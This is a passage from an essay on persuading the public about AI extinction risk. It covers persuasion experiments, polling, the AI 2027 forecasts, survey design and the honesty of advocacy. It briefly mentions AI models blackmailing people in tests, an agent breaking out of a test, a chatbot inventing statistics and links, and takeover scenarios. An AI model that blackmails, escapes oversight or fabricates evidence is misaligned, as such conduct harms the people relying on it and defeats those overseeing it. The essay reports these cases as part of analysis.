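Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on what schools should teach. A single generic message moved attitudes about as much as a six-turn conversation or a message tailored to the reader's politics and background. The typical shift was 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing, in which the model asked questions to draw out people's own reasons to change, was often the least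 effective.

The two projects' findings on conversation may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. If a message moves people by 3 points, that advantage is only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences much below 1.5 points. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

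On this evidence, adding relevant facts persuades more than tailoring the message. The number of facts may not be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategy, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also have sounded more confident or better informed. Even if the number does matter, a person can't match the version of GPT-4o that produced 25 checkable claims in nine minutes.

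That version was also less accurate when it concentrated on information, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An advocate can therefore check each fact and drop any that fail without becoming less persuasive.

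Messages about jobs need this check as much as messages about extinction. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises the polling firm Blue Rose Research's test of a political advertisement that said projections showed AI eliminating 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology think tank that usually favours light regulation, makes the fair objection that mainstream economists estimate nothing close to that.

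### How much voters care in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were even more worried about humans using AI to harm one another. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders, writing for the Associated Press under the same title, report that large majorities in the same poll wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI and the protection of workers.

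Far fewer people vote on AI risk than worry about it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. The survey came before the Hugging Face break-in, but voters' priorities hadn't changed much by the November midterms. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first in one poll (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), and another put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

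Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. That fits the ranking of messages, but fewer workers fear for their own jobs than one might expect. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Data centres are a more widespread local complaint. Seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use and have no opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

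### Matching the message to the goal

The best message depends on what the advocate wants people to do after hearing it.

| Goal | Message | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concern about catastrophe | Describe the danger directly, starting from a real incident | Hoes and Gilardi, the 1,200-person experiment, Engagious | Effects on beliefs are modest and may fade |
| Support for a policy | Name a particular rule and explain why it would work | The 1,200-person experiment, Engagious | Most people already support safety rules |
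| Action | Begin with children or jobs, then ask for one definite step | Trippenbach and colleagues | Nobody counted what people did |

Campaigns most need people to act, now that so many are already concerned, but the evidence is weakest on what gets them to do so. Children may be a safer theme than jobs, despite the slightly lower score, because the three messages about children did consistently well and people tend to see their own job as their own problem. The action a campaign requests should match its theme. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots has not asked for limits on superintelligence, and laws about chatbots may or may not help to bring those limits about.

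The choice of message also depends on the policy an advocate wants. There is some reason to use the more frightening version when arguing for a pause, since it did best on that question in the 1,200-person experiment. Someone who wants a regulator can use more of the same article to explain what the regulator would do.

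## How concrete arguments go wrong

Even a concrete message that suits its audience can go wrong. A vivid story may convince people for a bad reason or contain a detail that critics can easily attack. People who agreed because of one harm may support only a remedy for that harm, or feel cheated when they learn that the advocate was mainly worried about another.

### Detail and probability

By the conjunction rule, two things are never more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

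P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule. They described Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked respondents whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

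Some critics think respondents took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment avoids that problem. One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave higher estimates. Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first statement to mean a break without an invasion.

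The second group had a partial excuse, because the mention of Poland suggested a reason for a break that the first group may not have thought of. A story about AI can also help this way, for example by showing how software could do physical damage. But a listener who learns of a new route to catastrophe should raise their estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, which should never be lower than their estimate for the story.

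Suppose a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

That is about 11%, and even at 95% each it would be only 60%. If the details tend to go together, the whole story is more likely than this, but never more likely than its least likely detail. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, most details in a story aren't needed for catastrophe to happen, so 11% is the probability of the story, not of catastrophe. A skeptic who multiplies the probabilities of the details in the Sable story and concludes that extinction is almost impossible makes the opposite mistake.

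An advocate should suspect this problem when a listener finds the full story more believable than the general claim behind it, or repeats the plot as a prediction. It is better to give the general claim and its probability first, then offer the story as one example. Asking about numbers of cases also helps, because people then break the conjunction rule much less often. The advocate could ask, "Out of 100 worlds that build superintelligence, in how many do people lose control? In how many of those does it happen the way it does in this story?"

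### The dates in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI takes over the company's coding and then, during 2027, becomes superintelligent. In the "race" ending AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and the other ending, "slowdown", is more hopeful. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

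The authors wrote that they were depicting "one of many possible futures". Lifland, one of them, explained why they chose one in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. Specific predictions also let people check years later who was right.

They also let people attack the specifics. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The authors' model relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a human would need. On one of the model's curves, that length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, together they take no longer than:

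4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore implies that AI will complete tasks of any length within four years, even if it starts with tasks that take a nanosecond. titotal admits that one could defend the curve as an approximation for a short period, but AI 2027 gave little reason to choose it. titotal counts at least six curves that arguably fit the same data, with predictions for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms, and had already released a new version of the model that predicted dates a year or two later than the original.

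This was a strong critique of the model, but titotal examined only the forecast of when AI would outdo human programmers, so the critique provides no evidence about whether such an AI would turn on people.

Many readers also misunderstood the forecast in *AI 2027*. 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and not their median, the date by which they gave even odds. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remaining 50% to later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2029 and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but a year in the title makes that uncertainty easy to forget.

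The table shows the two main forecasters' median forecasts for when AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, taken from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
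| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) | Same range |

When the forecast dates moved later, newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had compared two different kinds of estimate, the old modal year and the date the new model gave for median inputs. But the forecasters had pushed their estimates later, and they conceded that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently.

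In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, their preliminary figure was 75%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. The term means an AI so good that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the world's best researchers without any AI.

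Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. By their reading, AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, so the company was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The model had therefore been badly wrong, this time because its forecast was too slow.

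Someone who took the danger seriously only because of the date would have relaxed after the January revision and panicked after the November one, though neither revision was about what AI would do to people. The November forecast doesn't make the extinction ending more accurate. It also doesn't fix the 2025 model, since a poor calculation can produce a nearly correct date.

An advocate has probably run into this problem if a discussion of whether AI is dangerous has turned into one about whether 2027 is the right year. The best time to prevent it is at the start, by saying which details the conclusion depends on. In *AI 2027*, the company's name doesn't matter. The speed of progress matters because it determines how long people would have to react, and the AI's goals matter most. An advocate should also give a range of dates and add predictions that people can check along the way. Redwood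 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asked Anthropic for such intermediate predictions, while giving the company some credit for making a forecast at all.

### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem with dates by not giving any. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate "hard calls", such as when and how something will happen, from "easy calls" about the eventual outcome. For example, you can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without predicting how each molecule will move. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, lists in a review of the book what they don't claim to know: when companies will build superintelligence, what methods they will use, or what steps it would take to kill people. They tell Sable's story only as an illustration, so showing that one of its steps is unrealistic doesn't refute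 their argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can try out their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on an AI that could. If so, no experiment on today's systems can settle whether they are right, which leaves a skeptic with little to test. Barnett and colleagues call this approach closer to theology than science. They also deny that there is a sharp line between the two stages. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft off, they point out, but Microsoft couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle stage, and think people will be able to notice and fix problems during it.

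A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but listeners should worry when someone is nearly certain of it. The comparison with ice doesn't justify that certainty, because nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything. People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the path to it, but they can do this with ice because they have watched a lot of it melt. Similarly, they can predict that Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky and Soares also use as an example, will beat a person because it has done so many times.

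Leaving out the path also makes it harder to choose a policy. Asterisk's critical review *More Was Possible* argues that even slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and different laws. An advocate can answer both objections by giving two or three paths to the same outcome and saying what evidence would make each one less likely. If a skeptic then refutes one path, that doesn't refute the others, but the advocate should lower the overall probability they give the outcome.

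### A narrow harm and a narrow remedy

An advocate who leads with one harm may get a law against that harm and nothing else. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It should help the victims, but enforcing it will teach regulators little about whether companies can control their AI agents, because nudification apps do what their users ask.

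Legislators added the ban to the EU's AI Act in an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So a popular narrow measure passed together with a delay to broader ones, though this doesn't show that the ban caused the delay. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so some of the broader law came before the ban.

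California is another mixed case. Governor Gavin Newsom first signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later, in October 2025, he signed SB 243, which requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be children to take a break. Concern for children evidently didn't crowd out concern about catastrophe that year. But Tegmark's plan is to start with child safety, and SB 243 became law too late for its passage to have prepared the way for SB 53.

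The best argument for starting with narrow laws is that they build capacity and attention. Officials who enforce one hire technical staff and learn how to get records out of companies, and politicians who have regulated AI once may find it easier to do so again. The ozone treaty grew this way, from a partial limit to a ban. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did much less to restrain the arms race. One difference is that the first ozone limits applied to the same chemicals as the later ban, so governments could tighten a system they already had. The test ban included no system for controlling the number of warheads.

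An advocate can therefore ask whether a narrow law would create something a broader law needs. SB 243 mostly wouldn't, because companies will have to send their annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has no reason to learn how to test an agent for deception.

The warning sign is a listener who agrees with everything and replies, "Then let's ban those apps." The advocate can support that and also propose a measure that addresses both dangers. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, could cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm as well as an agent that breaks out of a test. The advocate still has to explain why the second kind of incident matters, because the first doesn't make that obvious.

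### When listeners learn the main concern

Suppose an advocate tells a group of parents about the harm chatbots have done to teenagers and collects their signatures for "safer AI". The advocate later shows the signatures to legislators as support for a ban on superintelligence. Everything the parents heard was true, but they didn't know what they were supporting. When they find out, they may feel misled and stop believing what they heard about chatbots too. This would also confirm the suspicion of skeptics such as LeCun that people in AI safety have an agenda.

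An advocate can honestly argue from a premise the listener shares, even if their own main concern is different, as long as the premise is true, it supports the action under discussion, and the listener is free to find out the rest. For example, a doctor may tell a smoker how much money they would save by quitting. The doctor is mainly worried about cancer, but the smoker knows that, and the money is still a good reason to quit. It becomes concealment when the advocate keeps quiet about the main concern because the listener might refuse if they knew.

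People can support a case they only half believe and still be open about their doubts. According to Asterisk, Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to general readers while noting that they were much less certain than its authors about the main premise. Asterisk's reviewer still objects to promoting the book on the sole ground that it draws attention to AI risk.

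Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title, so no reader can discover it too late. When Alexander was making grants and asked their institute why he should fund it, the answer was "moral clarity", he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Most advocates don't need to be so blunt in their first sentence. With the parents, it would be enough to say something like this before asking for a signature:

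> My biggest worry is that companies will build AI that nobody can control. You may think that's far-fetched, but you don't have to agree with me to sign this. It asks companies to report when a chatbot harms a child. I also support it because the same reports could warn us about more dangerous systems.

Some parents may decide not to sign after hearing this. Those who do sign will have agreed only to the reporting rule, so the advocate can't count them as supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

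## Testing whether anyone was persuaded

An advocate who has found the disputed premise and avoided these mistakes still doesn't know whether the argument worked. Listeners may agree out of politeness. A campaign's signature count doesn't show who already held the view, and a best-worst ranking shows which message people preferred, not whether it changed their beliefs. The advocate needs a test that could show that nobody changed their mind.

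### What a sound test needs

The effect of an argument is the difference between what people believe after hearing it and what they would have believed without it. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so researchers randomly assign people to two groups, present the argument to only one, and compare what the groups believe afterward. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else.

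The second group should read or watch something too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants in the immigration part of the study watched a video unrelated to politics. Having this control group lets researchers measure how much answers change just because people are tired, have seen the question before, or guess what the researcher wants. It also helps to ask everyone the question both before and after, because people's starting estimates differ so much that a small change would otherwise be hard to see.

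Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a test on AI risk that had most of these features. In 2016 Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The differences among the four AI essays could have been due to chance.

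Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 1,280 skipped the second. If the essays had annoyed many of the people who skipped it, the lasting effect would look larger than it was. One commenter also suspected that readers gave higher answers to be polite to a writer they liked. Comparing them with the control group can't rule this out, because the control group read an essay about simulations and had no reason to be polite about AI.

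Alexander didn't measure what people did afterwards, and opinions are a poor guide to that. In the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, arguing for or against it. Three of the four models in the last experiment changed people's beliefs by broadly similar amounts in both directions. But conversations against the theory raised the share of people willing to post against it by 22 percentage points, while conversations in favour raised the share willing to post in support by nine points at most. Even these were mock posts, and a better test would count real actions.

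### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts tested its list of arguments on about 570 Americans in 2024. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four rounds, the main one with 500 people. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

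In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by 1.3 points. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their estimate had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control about AI's potential to contribute substantially to music production, but it was introduced to participants as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third worst at raising estimates but third best on how compelling people found it. So asking people whether an argument is compelling, as many message tests do, may reveal little about whether it changes their beliefs.

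Expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, but only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking, so this is weak evidence against campaigns that lead with famous names. One reader also noticed that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and moves down after learning this has been persuaded by the experts, but a test that counts only upward movement would record a failure.

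In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The removal probably caused the reversal, but different people took part in each round, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Skeptics will usually know the counterarguments or soon find them. As another reader suggested, it would be more informative to test the argument together with the best objection and the advocate's answer to it.

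People's answers changed more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. They also gave much lower estimates when choosing from buttons, two of which offered "less than 1%" and "1–5%". A test should therefore use the same kind of input for everyone.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large samples. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

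people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference between the groups that the test should detect, and SD is the standard deviation of people's individual changes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

Suppose changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is an assumption that a pilot could check. To detect the 1.3 points from the AI Impacts poll, a test needs:

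2 × 7.84 × 225 / 1.69 ≈ 2,100 people per group

The control argument in the main round had about 45 respondents. The table shows how quickly the number needed falls for larger effects. The costs are based on *Effective AI Outreach*, for which Wilson paid $125.71 to survey 80 people for about three minutes each.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Cost for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 2,100 | $6,600 |
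| 3 points | 392 | $1,200 |
| 5 points | 142 | $450 |
| 10 points | 36 | $110 |

A small organisation can afford to test whether its message moves people by three points or more. It probably can't afford to rank ten messages that differ by one point each, and it shouldn't use a small poll to choose between them.

### What a control group reveals

Wilson's pilot surveyed those 80 people and 20 friends and family members, and 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophe. Each participant read one of four texts on AI risk. There was no control text, and Wilson did not ask how concerned participants were before they read. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", so participants could guess which answer was expected.

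A story about people gradually losing control of AI appeared to be the most effective text, but each text had only 25 readers, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The text about expert opinion came second, although expert opinion had come last in the AI Impacts poll. Neither study is large enough to settle which result is right.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment, though it mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", changes how people see it. This wording made little or no difference. Of the 815 participants, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests. The others read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation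 systems.

| Average change after reading (five-point scales) | "Doomsday" packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Compared with the neutral packets, the "Doomsday" packet lowered the first two ratings by about half a point each. The last row shows why a control group is necessary. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell in every group, probably because the researchers used more extreme statements after the reading than before it. One of the later statements said that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among people who had read the warnings, but without the other groups for comparison, the packet would seem to have made them, if anything, less worried.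 Hou and colleagues judged the packet only by its before-and-after change, so they classed this result as inconclusive.

The packet mixed theory, expert authority and observed evidence, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The researchers didn't survey participants again later. The experiment does show that a single reading session can change some opinions about AI, at least for a few minutes.

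### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes discussing common objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised them, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after.

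The average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar, if AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
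| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the claim that training on human writing might make AI easier to align. That is possible, but the 20% is only two people out of ten, so the true share of such experts who would lower their estimate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

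The pattern among newcomers fits Gates's impression that people who have never thought about advanced AI are easier to persuade. Slate Star Codex found weaker support for this, since readers with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points on the ten-point scale, which wasn't clearly different from the average of 0.5. The Harvard survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments may have changed how much people thought they had known.

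The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. The audience had also chosen to come, and 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

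Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, and his co-author on the study was his interviewer. The two men list most of these weaknesses themselves. The survey was anonymous, but some audience members may still have wanted to give the answer Soares hoped for. Organisers who expect more applicants than seats could avoid several of these problems by allocating seats by lottery and surveying everyone who applied.

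### Would it work for a false claim?

A sound test can show that an argument persuades people, but not that the argument is good. Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (October 2025) announced a chatbot built to convince people that AI might kill everyone. Users were asked to rate how helpful its answer was, on a scale that ended in "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46, apparently out of ten. Only people who chose to respond are counted, and some of them already agreed, so the ratings are weak evidence of how many minds the chatbot changed.

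The blogger titotal tried the chatbot and found that it had invented a 69% figure, a quotation and several links. Samin answered that the page carried a warning about false links and that most conversations were about arguments, not surveys. Another reader asked, "Is this the kind of thing that depends on being right?" Samin said yes, because the chatbot made valid arguments. But Samin kept its instructions private because someone could alter them to argue for anything.

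*Asymmetric Weapons* (Ravid, 2021) explains Alexander's term for a weapon that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. Alexander's example is logical debate, which favours whoever is right, at least in ideal conditions. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one reader pointed out that almost any useful tool could serve either side, so what matters is whether it serves both equally well. That seems the right standard. Clear writing, for example, can help a liar, but it also makes a bad argument easier to catch.

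Conversations with AI models often fail this test. When Costello and colleagues told a model with its safeguards removed to argue for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when they told it to argue against one, belief fell by 12.1. Nearly all of the theories were false. In another experiment, they told a standard model to use only accurate information. When told to argue for a theory, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When told to argue against one, it still lowered belief by 11.0. The accuracy rule therefore favoured the truth, but the model could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, as can an advocate who checks every fact.

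People don't reliably notice when they are being misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer. Students who were told the correct answer after each conversation learned to distrust a model that was always wrong. Students who weren't told went along with that model 48% of the time. People who hear a case for or against AI catastrophe are in the same position as the second group, because nobody can tell them the right answer.

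For the same reason, advocates can't test the honesty of a method on AI catastrophe alone. They can test it on settled questions by having the same writer or chatbot argue for true and false claims under the same rules. If the false claims persuade people just as well, the method's success with AI risk isn't evidence that listeners recognised good reasons. They can also have someone write the best case that AI catastrophe is unlikely. If that moves people just as far in the other direction, people may be following whatever they read last.

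### A test a small organisation could run

This plan compares an argument for AI risk, an argument against it, and a text on another subject.

1. Before starting, publish the main question, the smallest change that would matter, and the result that would make you drop the message.
2. Recruit 1,800 people through a survey company without mentioning AI, and assign 600 at random to each text. If 35% drop out within a month, as in Alexander's experiment, 390 will remain in each group. That is just about enough to detect a difference of three points.
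3. Make the texts equally long, and check the facts in all of them equally strictly. Each argument should include the best objection and a reply.
4. Begin with the open question that the Existential Risk Observatory uses, which asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It shows who thinks of AI without a prompt. Then ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, among questions about other risks, with a box to type the number in.
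5. After the reading, repeat the questions and offer a real choice. For example, give everyone a $1 bonus that they can keep or donate to an AI safety charity or a food bank, and count the donations.
6. Ask the same questions a month later. Report how many people left each group, since an argument that drives people away may look better among those who stay.
7. Compare the changes between groups, give the margin of error, and publish the result even if nothing happened.

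At the price Wilson paid, the first session would cost about $2,800, plus up to $1,800 in bonuses. A longer survey and the follow-up would add to that. An organisation that can't afford it could cut the cost by a third by leaving out the argument against AI risk, but it could then no longer check whether readers are persuaded by any well-written text.
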